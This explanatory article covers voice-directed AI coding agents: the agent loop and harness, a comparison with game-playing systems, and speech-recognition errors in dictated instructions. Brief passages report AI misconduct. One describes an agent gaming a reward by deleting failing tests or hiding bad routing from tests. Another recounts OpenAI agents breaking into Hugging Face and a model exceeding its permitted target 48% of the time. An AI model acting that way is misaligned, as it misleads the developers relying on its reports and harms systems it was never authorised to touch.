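# Voice-directed AI agents and how they change software and models

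## What a voice-directed agent is

A voice-directed agent is an AI system that takes a spoken request and carries it out by using tools, editing software, or changing which model a system runs and how that model behaves. Spoken dialogue systems existed long before these agents. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) describes the earlier systems as chains of separate modules for recognising words, tracking the conversation, looking things up and speaking the reply. Each system mostly handled one narrow domain. The newer systems can do open-ended work on a computer. NIST, the US standards agency, says agents now do tasks such as writing and debugging code and managing email, and can work for hours on their own.

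Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a voice-directed agent, "Move the support bot to the smaller model, keep the large one for refunds, and don't deploy until the tests pass." The support bot is a chat program that answers customers, and a large, expensive AI model now writes all its answers. The shop wants to use a smaller, cheaper model for routine questions and keep the large one for refunds, where mistakes cost money. Deploying means releasing the changed version to customers. The tests are small programs that check whether the software still works as intended.

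The example involves three models. Two answer the shop's customers. The developer talks to the third, which runs inside the agent.

### Model, harness, tool call, context window

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it judges the task done.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanics for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model takes in these numbers and produces new ones, which software turns back into text. The model only produces tokens, so it cannot open a file or start a program. On its own, it would answer the developer with a few paragraphs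 on how to switch a support bot to a smaller model.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its context and enforces permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, similarly describes a model that reasons, tools that act, and a harness that provides the tools and manages the model's context.

A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format for the harness to carry out, such as running a command or editing a file. At the start, the harness gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. Codex's list includes a tool for running commands. A call to it must name the command, and can add the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt for the next round. Because the harness carries out the calls, it can also refuse them. According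 to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a refusal in Anthropic's kit for building agents goes back to the model as the result of the call. The model then typically tries another way or reports that it could not go on.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call, input and output together. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* compares it to desk space. It fills quickly because Codex resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, including all earlier tool calls and their outputs, and Bolin notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary, and advises people to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads.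 The summary could, for example, drop the shop developer's instruction "don't deploy until the tests pass", which came at the very start of the conversation.

### Once round the loop

Bolin and Anthropic describe essentially the same loop. With the invented request it might go like this:

1. The harness puts the developer's words into the prompt, together with the tool list and some standing instructions. The model's first output is a tool call: search the project for the place that determines which model the support bot uses. The harness runs the search and returns a settings file, in which one line names the large model for every conversation.
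2. The model now requests an edit. The smaller model becomes the default, and a new rule sends conversations about refunds to the large one. The harness changes the file and confirms that it has done so.
3. The model requests a test run. One test fails: a pretend customer writes "I want my money back", never uses the word "refund", and ends up with the smaller model. With that failure in the prompt, the model requests a second edit and another test run, and this time everything passes.
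4. The model either requests the deployment or replies to the developer that the change is ready. A reply that contains no tool call ends the loop.

A fixed script could not have taken the third step. Nobody had mentioned customers who ask for refunds. The failure came back as text, and the agent chose its next action based on that text.

Anthropic's documentation describes a similar made-up session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests. After these three rounds of tool calls, it reports in a fourth, text-only round that all three tests pass. Anthropic calls each round a turn, whereas Bolin uses "turn" for the whole process from request to reply, so the two companies' figures for "turns" are not comparable. A developer can also cap the number of rounds,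 and a cap of two would have stopped this session before the edit.

The end of an agent's loop does not establish that the work is right. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop usually stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Runs also end because they reach a spending limit or hit an error. Bolin adds that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the machine, rather than its closing message. A developer who hears "done, all tests pass" has heard only a report on that code and may never have looked at it.

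### Three requests in one sentence

The developer's sentence takes a few seconds to say, and its parts ask for rather different things.

To follow the instruction "Keep the large one for refunds", the agent has to change software by writing a rule that identifies refund conversations and sends them to the large model. Like any code, the rule can be wrong, as it was for the customer who wanted money back, and a good test will catch the error.

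The request "Move the support bot to the smaller model" swaps one existing model for another. It may take only one line in the settings file, less work than the refund rule, but it affects much more, because nearly every answer a customer gets will now come from a different model. The answers may get worse even if all the software tests pass. Other requests involve changing how a model behaves, which can mean new instructions or further training.

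"Don't deploy until the tests pass" sets a condition on when to act and doesn't ask for any change. It is probably the easiest part of the sentence to get wrong. The developer may want the agent to deploy as soon as the tests pass, or may only be ruling out an early deployment and intend to decide later. The instruction also leaves open which tests count and whether the existing ones cover refunds. A colleague would know from habit, or ask. An agent can ask too, since the loop can end with a question to the person. Once someone has settled the meaning, the system can either rely on the model to follow the condition or have the harness block the deployment command until a person gives approval.

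### Changes that outlast the conversation

Reconfiguration is a lasting change to the software, tools, settings or model that a system uses, as opposed to a single answer. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) contains a small example. A Codex user can choose a different model for one session, or write the model's name into a settings file so that every later session starts with it. Both take about the same effort, but only the change to the settings file is a reconfiguration.

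If the developer had only asked which model the support bot uses, a wrong answer would have misinformed one person, who could check it. A wrong line in the live settings keeps affecting customers until somebody notices, and those customers took no part in the conversation and do not know that it happened.

The edit in the second step of the loop is easy to undo because Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it. Anthropic says these saved copies cannot undo actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments. The deployment is harder to undo, even if the shop can restore the old version, because customers will have received answers in the meantime and some may have acted on them.

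The US government has made a similar distinction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments only on securing agents whose actions can create "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as quoted by the news site MeriTalk. Reconfiguration is slightly broader because it also includes changes an agent makes to its own tools and settings.

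In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described programming by talking, which he called "vibe coding", in a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy talked to a coding agent through a dictation program, accepted every change, and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines each change adds and removes. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", which would not include a support bot with real customers. By January 2026, Scientific American reports, he was "mostly programming in English", and the next month he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Voice input also spread through the main coding agents. It began to reach Claude Code users in March 2026 (TechBriefly, *Anthropic rolls out voice mode for Claude Code to developers*, 2026). GitHub's command-line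 agent added it in June (GitHub, *Copilot CLI improved UI rubber duck prompt scheduling and voice input*, 2026), and Codex added continuing spoken conversation in July (Forlini, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, 2026).

### From speech to a checked result

When OpenAI (2026) introduced a desktop app for Codex, it wrote that the core challenge had shifted from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them. OpenAI had a reason to say this, since it was launching a product for that purpose, but the invented request supports the claim. The edits are small, and most of what can go wrong is in turning the spoken sentence into the right edits and then finding out whether they worked.

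Speech first has to become an instruction. With dictation, software turns the speech into text, as Anthropic's *Voice dictation* describes for Claude Code, so the agent receives a written instruction and never processes sound. With live voice, the person has an ongoing spoken conversation with one model, which can hand the task to a separate agent and keep talking while that agent works.

In both cases, a provisional reading of the speech at some point becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. Xu and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. Before it, the system can freely change its guess about what the speaker meant. They distinguish this boundary from the end of the speech. With the shop's request, for example, a system might correctly detect that the developer has paused after "move the support bot to the smaller model" and still be wrong to start work, because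 the developer has not yet mentioned the exception for refunds.

After commitment, the agent works first on the software and the tools around it, then on the model behind the support bot. A person or a system then has to check the result, and Xu and colleagues distinguish several events that "done" can mean. An agent can choose a tool without running it, run a command without producing the intended change, or produce that change without giving the person what they wanted. At the shop, the deployment command might run but leave the old settings in place. Or it might correctly install new settings whose refund rule misses half the refunds.

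Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for the sequence of executing an authorised action, observing the result, comparing it with the intention, repairing any mismatch, and telling the person the outcome. They find that developers are combining speech, memory and tools in single systems faster than anyone is observing what those systems do from end to end. Somebody must also have had the authority to allow the action. At the shop, that might be the developer or whoever is responsible for refunds, who was not in the room when the developer spoke.

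## How such agents differ from game-playing systems

Programs that choose an action, observe the result and choose again existed before language models, and the best known of them play games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board. An agent that edits a shop's software can look like the same kind of program working in a larger environment, and some researchers hold roughly that view.

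### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Go offers too many moves at each turn, and its games last too long, for a program to examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with this using two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The policy network selected moves, which reduced the breadth of the search tree (the branching set of possible continuations) because the program could concentrate on a few promising moves. The value network evaluated positions, which reduced the tree's depth because the program could judge a position without playing the game out.

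AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs:

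(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the board position and θ is the network's weights. The outputs are **p**, a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v, a number that estimates the final result, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move rather than simply playing the move its network rated most probable. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that few simulations have tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages for all the moves that led there. The share of simulations that went through each possible first move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually a better guide than **p** because it accounts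 for what happens several moves later.

To produce training data, the program plays both sides of a game, picking moves at random in proportion to **π**, until the rules end the game with a result z. Training then adjusts the weights so as to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network gave v = 0.6 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. With a prediction of −0.9, the term would be 0.01.

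The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It is the negative sum, over all legal moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's. If the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the term is about 1.19. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.64, if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore pushes the network to produce directly the probabilities that previously took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from the improved network and can find better moves again.

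The third term is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance details of particular games.

The formula contains nothing specific to chess. AlphaZero started with almost no information about chess except the exact rules, which it used to compute the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. It trained for nine hours, over 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

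A game-playing system can also work without search. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method behind DQN, short for deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from raw screen images. The network estimates the total future score for each joystick action, and the program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the program picks random moments from its stored past play and moves the network's estimate for the action taken closer to the points that followed plus the best estimate for the next screen. DQN has no copy of the rules and doesn't look ahead, but it still needs a score and a game that it can restart.

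### "Win" and "move the support bot"

For AlphaZero, the rules of chess determine z, the outcome of the game. A short program can compute z from the final position, and two people who know the rules will agree about who won. AlphaZero also has no input through which a user could ask for something else, such as a game that a beginner would enjoy. Someone who wanted that would have to change how AlphaZero calculates z and retrain it.

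The instruction "Move the support bot to the smaller model" comes with no such calculation. It leaves unclear whether "the support bot" includes the version that answers emails, and whether conversations already under way should switch models. The developer presumably wants to save money, but the instruction doesn't specify how much worse the routine answers may become. Two agents could make different edits that both fit the instruction. Which edit is right depends on what the developer wants, and the developer may not have thought about that yet.

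One could replace the instruction with a reward, a number for the agent to maximise, such as the money saved so long as all tests pass. The agent could then send refunds to the smaller model wherever the tests would not detect it, or delete the tests that fail. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this as specification gaming, in which a system reaches the stated objective by an easier route that nobody intended. It attributes the problem to a wrong or incomplete description of the task, not to the learning algorithm.

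An instruction is even less complete than that reward. A language model can partly make up for this because it has learned from human text what people usually mean. A good coding agent should know without being told that deleting the refund test is cheating. But the model can still guess wrong, and it has little information for settling the questions about email and half-finished conversations unless it asks the developer.

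### Moves, verdicts and second attempts

AlphaZero chooses from a fixed set of moves. Go has 362, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues encoded 4,672 moves for chess by combining each of the 64 squares with 73 ways for a piece to leave it. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero.

An agent with a tool for running commands can write any command. The model picks each token from a fixed list, much as a game-playing system picks from a set of legal moves, but a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. This number probably matters less than the lack of exact rules for what a command will do. AlphaZero can search ahead because it can compute exactly what position follows a move. A deployment command may do one thing on a test server and another on the live one, and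 often the only way to find out is to run it.

Feedback also differs. AlphaZero got a correct result after every training game, which required only computer time. The shop's tests are just as exact, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. If customers now get worse answers, the shop might find out weeks later from complaints, which the developer and the person responsible for refunds might interpret differently.

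AlphaZero could also lose millions of games without harming anyone. The shop's agent can redo its edits and test runs on a copy of the software as often as the budget allows. After deployment, though, a wrong answer about a refund reaches a real customer, and the agent can't undo that by starting over.

AlphaZero also cannot act on anything outside the board, whereas an agent with network access can do so in many ways. OpenAI built a test around an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. This large improvement is in the model's behavior, whereas in chess a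 filter blocks every illegal move, whatever the network has learned.

### Four traits of agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of existing systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. It borrows a list of four traits from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). The more a system has of these traits, particularly in combination, the more agency that paper ascribes to it. AlphaZero and the shop's agent score more evenly on the list than one might expect.

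*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told concretely how to do it. Both systems have a lot of it. AlphaZero received no advice on openings and discovered the twelve most popular human ones, and the developer never tells the agent which file to edit. But the developer's sentence also leaves open what the goal is, and none of the four traits covers that.

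*Directness of impact* is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Chan and colleagues describe factory robots that may run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making as autonomous but without agency. AlphaZero seems similar. The shop's agent scores high if it can deploy on its own. With the same model, it scores much lower if the harness holds every deployment until a person approves it.

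*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. AlphaZero is more goal-directed than voice-directed agents because all of its training optimizes a single number.

*Long-term planning* covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions far into the future. AlphaZero may play a hundred moves in a game, and only the final result counts. The support bot request took about four steps, though other agent tasks run for hours.

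So the claim that the shop's agent is "more agentic" than AlphaZero depends almost entirely on one item on the list, directness of impact, which a change in permissions can alter in a minute.

### The argument that both are the same

In reinforcement learning, the field that AlphaZero and DQN come from, an agent is a learner and decision-maker that acts on an environment and tries to maximise the rewards it receives. Chan and colleagues quote this definition from the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Game-playing systems fit it fully. The shop's agent fits it less well, because it receives no numerical reward while it works on the request. A reinforcement learning researcher could fairly object that game-playing systems were called agents first and that the term was only later applied to the newer systems.

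A stronger objection is that language models, by training on human text, lost the ability to discover new knowledge the way AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes this argument, but concedes that game-playing systems "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. Training on human text gave language models the missing breadth. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to regain the ability to discover new knowledge by learning from the results of their own actions, which they call experience.

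Silver and Sutton already had some evidence. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more with the help of a proof-checking program. It became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model developed problem-solving strategies when training rewarded success instead of showing the model how to solve problems. Silver and Sutton add that coding skills increasingly depend on training in which the model runs code and sees what happens. A test that passes or fails gives a result as exact as z, the outcome of a game in AlphaZero's training. A modern coding agent may therefore owe a good part of its skill to training much like AlphaZero's, and the objection seems right on this point.

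Silver and Sutton are less convincing about how a developer's spoken request becomes a reward. They suggest that a neural network could build the reward from what the user asks for. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number, then adjust the formula according to the user's later satisfaction. For the shop, it might combine costs, refund errors and complaints. They offer this only as one possible approach. The network still has to interpret the request when it selects the signals, and a bad selection would misdirect everything the agent learns afterwards. Silver and Sutton accept that their method cannot guarantee perfect alignment, and they warn that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

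*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) is more cautious about how widely rewards can be used at present. It links AlphaGo's success to a well-defined environment and reward, and describes reinforcement learning for real-world language agents as still highly challenging, partly because reliable rewards are missing. It proposes training an agent on the states that follow its own actions, without rewards. For example, the page that appears after an agent clicks the wrong button gives it information about that button, even if nobody scores the click.

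### Cicero and SIMA 2

Two systems fall between AlphaZero and the shop's agent. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, used language but took no instructions. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then move their units at the same time to try to control as many supply centres on a map as they can.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why self-play was not enough. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In a game where players need allies, a program that has only played itself may settle on habits that people don't share. Earlier programs trained this way had developed languages that no human could interpret. The team therefore trained Cicero's dialogue model on messages from 40,408 human games,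 and penalised its planning component for straying too far from human play.

The planner predicted every player's moves and chose Cicero's. It then gave the dialogue model an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it was addressing, and the dialogue model wrote a message to match. Another player's request for support in an attack could change the plan, because the planner recalculated after every message. But the planner chose whatever looked best for Cicero, and no user could tell it to lose gracefully or to protect France. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

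SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, takes instructions from a user. It is a version of the company's Gemini language model, further trained on video games, and it sees only the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that a user can tell the agent to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", sketch the object it should find, or give directions in several steps. The agent can ask what an ambiguous request means. The tasks used to measure its performance had written instructions.

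SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on the games it was trained on and came close to human players, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. In Minecraft, which it was not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. Most of this performance came from training on gameplay. Two Gemini models without that training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, despite considerable work on their prompts.

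In research environments, the team could use the game's internal state to check whether the agent had succeeded. In commercial games, it often had to look for text on the screen, and where that failed, it asked people to judge videos of the play. The raters did not always agree, so the team collected five judgements per video. Even in a game, then, people can disagree about whether an agent has followed an instruction in ordinary words, whereas the rules of chess settle whether a position is checkmate.

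### Unfamiliar games in 2026

AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. Language models now play games they have never seen, a change that came within months. The main test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation announced in March 2026. It has 135 small visual games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) describes the scoring, which rewards players for finishing levels in few actions relative to people playing for the first time. A player who finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each scores 25%.

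In May the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Many smaller models still score below 10%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

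Part of the rise is due to the harness. The May scores came from ARC Prize's standard harness. In the current version of that harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Some of the earlier difficulty may also have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, though they are not exact copies. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people needed.

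Finishing a level doesn't prove that a model has understood it. In one of the May runs, Opus 4.7 solved the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no damage there, but the model kept this theory on the second level and never recovered. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the general point that success can leave competing explanations unresolved. Similarly, an agent could pass all the shop's software tests with a wrong idea of what a refund is if the test customers all happened to use the right words.

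### What experiments can't settle

The ARC games hide their goals, but each goal is fixed in the game's program, and a player who experiments enough can find it. The shop's agent could read every file and run every test and still not know whether "don't deploy until the tests pass" also gives permission to deploy once they do. Only the developer can answer that, and they may not have decided until the agent asks. This dependence on a person is the one difference in kind between an agent that acts on someone's words and a system that plays to win, and it has little to do with skill. SIMA 2 depends on a person in this way even inside a video game, while AlphaZero would not, however strong it became.

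The other differences are matters of degree, and several depend more on the set-up than on the type of system. Better tests make feedback more complete, and a faithful copy of the live support bot gives the agent more attempts. Consequences outside the system don't cleanly separate the two types either. Silver and Sutton list cooling data centres among the tasks that reinforcement learning has mastered, and a mistake there affects real machines. Conversely, an agent that works on a copy of the support bot in a sealed sandbox can't harm the shop's customers.

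## How dictation turns speech into a written instruction

People programmed by voice long before language models existed, mostly because typing was painful or impossible for them. The early tools recognized a fixed set of spoken commands, which the programmer had to learn.

### Voice coding before agents

Forristal and Shapiro, in *Enabling Natural Language Voice-to-Code Dictation in Talon Voice with LLMs*, trace the idea of dictating code back to VocalGenerator, a 2000 design that took a programming language's grammar (the formal rules for valid code) and produced an editor in which a programmer could build each construct by voice. In *An Assessment of a Speech-Based Programming Environment* (2005), Begel and Graham studied how programmers say code aloud and found ambiguities that written code doesn't have. For example, "print sum" could be a command to print something called "sum" or the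 single name print_sum. They built an editor add-on that used the surrounding program to choose between such readings. People quickly learned to write code with it, but recognition errors made it slower and more frustrating than typing. Speech worked better for large actions than for the details of syntax.

Talon Voice, which many disabled programmers use today, turns speech into text and checks it against a set of command rules for whatever program is open. If a rule matches, Talon runs the action attached to it, such as a few key presses. Each exact phrase has one action. To carry out the shop's request this way, the developer would have to open the settings file, go to the right line, select the model's name and dictate a new one, using a memorised command for each step. They would then have to write the refund rule piece by piece. One advantage of this strictness is that a misheard phrase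 often matches no rule, so Talon does nothing.

More natural phrasing did not help much as long as the programmer still had to direct every edit. Forristal and Shapiro describe a prototype that used natural-language commands with a fixed grammar. Seven disabled developers tried it and found the commands slow and wordy. They preferred short commands that they could customise and chain together.

With an agent, one sentence can replace a series of edits. The developer's 21-word request leads to a search, two edits and two test runs. OpenAI's *How Codex voice mode helps Jeremy Rose keep coding with less pain* (2026) describes an engineer who has had pain in his shoulders and hands for more than 20 years. Older dictation software could handle his English but not the symbols, file navigation and precise edits of programming. He now asks Codex to show him a function, reads it on the screen, and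 says what to change. Rose works on Codex himself, and the account is OpenAI's own publicity. But its explanation fits what Begel and Graham found two decades earlier, since the agent handles the syntax and the developer uses speech for the large actions.

Forristal and Shapiro tried to get the same benefit inside Talon by putting a language model between its speech recogniser and its command rules. The model turns an ordinary sentence into a plan of key presses and Talon actions, and software checks the plan's format before running it. They had planned user studies but not yet run them. The format check would not catch a well-formed plan based on a misheard sentence. Coding agents carry the same risk, because they will try to act on almost any sentence they receive.

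### From the microphone to the prompt

Dictation in Claude Code follows the usual steps. The developer turns it on with a command, holds down the space bar and talks. Anthropic explains that the program detects a held key from the rapid stream of repeated spaces it produces, so recording starts only after a brief warm-up. A developer who starts talking immediately could lose the first word of the instruction.

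The program streams the audio to Anthropic's servers, which do all the transcription. According to GitHub, users of its command-line agent instead pick a speech model and download it.

Anthropic has tuned its transcription for programming terms such as "regex" and "localhost". Claude Code also sends the names of the project and the current branch (a separate line of work in the project's version history) as hints with the audio. If the shop's developer is working on a branch called "refund-routing", the recogniser already has that name when the developer says it. Anthropic doesn't mention similar hints for file and function names, which are far more numerous.

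The words appear in the prompt as the developer speaks, dimmed until the transcription is final. When the developer releases the space bar, Claude Code inserts the final text at the cursor, so the developer can type an awkward name and speak the rest, or go back and dictate an extra clause into the middle. The text stays in the prompt until the developer presses Enter. Pressing Escape during recording or transcription discards the dictation and restores the prompt as it was.

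Developers can also send dictated text faster, without pressing Enter. In tap mode, one tap of the space bar starts the recording, and a second tap ends it and submits the text if it has at least three words. In hold mode, a setting called autoSubmit does the same when the developer releases the key. Shorter transcripts stay in the prompt until someone presses Enter, so that an accidental tap does not send a stray word. Because the rule depends only on length, "Deploy it now" goes straight to the agent, while "Don't deploy" stays in the prompt.

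In the ordinary hold mode, the transcript is only a draft until the developer presses Enter, so that keypress is what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary. Automatic submission moves the boundary to the end of the recording, so the developer first sees the final text after the agent has received it.

### Dictation in Codex

OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a similar procedure for the Codex desktop app. The user holds Ctrl+M while speaking, then edits or sends the transcribed prompt. The described procedure does not include automatic submission.

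Codex's terminal version had dictation only briefly. Jeremy Rose, the engineer with the injury, added it in February, and users held the space bar to dictate (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's release notes for version 0.118.0 list its removal. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI adds animated pets and config imports to Codex* (2026) reports that dictation in the desktop app gained a personal dictionary in May. Users enter abbreviations and phrases that the recogniser would otherwise get wrong. Claude Code picks its two hints without any effort from the user, but a dictionary can hold the unusual names that a particular developer uses every day.

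OpenAI says it keeps audio dictated to ChatGPT for as long as the chat stays in the user's history, and normally deletes it within 30 days after the user deletes the chat. A spoken instruction can therefore leave a recording as well as text, which might help if people later disagree about what someone asked for.

### What reading the transcript catches

A developer who reads the transcript before sending it will notice words that make no sense. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from spoken questions about code. "Async", a common programming keyword, became "a sink", and "ASCII" became "ask key". The function name getUserInfo became "get use run foe". One question about an error with realloc(), which resizes memory, ended in "real lock open close parentheses".

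Errors are harder to notice when the resulting text is still ordinary English. If the recogniser drops the last seven words of the shop's request, the prompt reads "Move the support bot to the smaller model, keep the large one for refunds." The sentence is complete and sensible, but the condition about the tests is missing. To catch the error, the developer has to compare the text with their memory of what they said, and people probably do that less carefully than they look for nonsense.

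Reading also can't settle an ambiguity that was already in the speech, such as whether the agent should deploy once the tests pass.

Correction takes effort too. *VoiceAlign* (2026) cites an older study in which people using speech spent 66% of their time correcting errors. Recognition was much worse then, and a developer with a keyboard can now fix a wrong word in a second or two. Correction is harder for people who dictate because typing hurts, and they depend on dictation the most. Blind programmers need a way to check the text without seeing it. *LipCoder* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding toolkit that gives feedback in speech and short sounds, but it was tried with only five visually impaired programmers, too few to show how well they can catch errors by ear.

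Automatic submission removes this check for everyone. The developer can still interrupt the agent after noticing a mistake, and the harness may still ask for approval before a deployment. But by then the agent is already working from the wrong sentence, and the request to deploy may look normal to a developer who believes the tests have passed.

### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

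WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the person said, S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D is the number of deletions (missing words) and I is the number of insertions (extra words). Software first lines up the transcript with the correct text in the way that needs the fewest edits. If "refunds" comes out as "re funds", that is one substitution and one insertion. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

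The shop's request has 21 words. If the recogniser drops "don't", the word error rate is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the last part becomes "and deploy until the tests pass", which no longer forbids deploying. An agent might ask about the odd phrase, or it might take it as permission to keep deploying new attempts until one passes. If the recogniser instead drops "the" before both "support bot" and "smaller model", the rate doubles to 2/21, or 9.5%, but the meaning stays the same.

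*SITAR* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a measure meant to avoid this. It sorts each difference between the transcript and the correct text by its consequences. Some differences affect only the wording, some change how a listener takes the message but not the intended outcome, and the worst change the outcome itself, including what someone decides or does. The worst difference in a transcript sets the basic score, and the number of differences only adjusts it within narrow limits, so any number of dropped "the"s counts as less serious than one dropped "don't". Lu and colleagues used language models to help produce the training scores, then trained a small model to assign scores directly, so that using the measure takes little compute.

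A low average error rate can also hide large differences between recognisers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 106 streamed English dictations resembling emails, notes and prompts to AI assistants. On quiet speech, error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%, with Zoom's system at 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe at 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, as someone in a shared office might, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, with 28% of the words left out, while OpenAI's rose only to 8.8%.

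All 106 dictations came from one person reading aloud. Mansoor and colleagues therefore repeated the whispering test on recordings of 107 speakers, and again a few systems lost many words while most lost hardly any.

Some speech is lost before it reaches the recogniser. Many apps use a small detector to decide which stretches of audio contain speech, and some discard the rest. Adding such a detector raised the open model Whisper's error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. Language settings can have a similar effect. When only English was selected for recordings that joined English with another language, three of the systems lost the other language's part in 86–99% of cases. Claude Code's dictation defaults to English.

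Even the "correct text" is less certain than the formula implies. The reader in this experiment departed from the script in 85 of the 106 messages, with repeated words, slips and spoken corrections. A recogniser that transcribed these faithfully would score worse against the script than one that tidied them up. Google's Gemini recogniser had an error rate of 6.9% on quiet speech with its default setting and 3.9% with a setting that removes fillers and false starts. The tidier version is usually better for a message to a colleague. It is probably better for an instruction to an agent too, unless the tidying removes a correction the speaker meant.

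### Repairing a transcript

A language model can often work out from context that "a sink" should be "async". Havare and colleagues gave raw transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to restore misheard code terms and symbols. They then tested whether a search system could find the code that each question was about. The right code was among the first five results 92% of the time with the original written questions, 87% with raw transcripts, and 90% with repaired transcripts.

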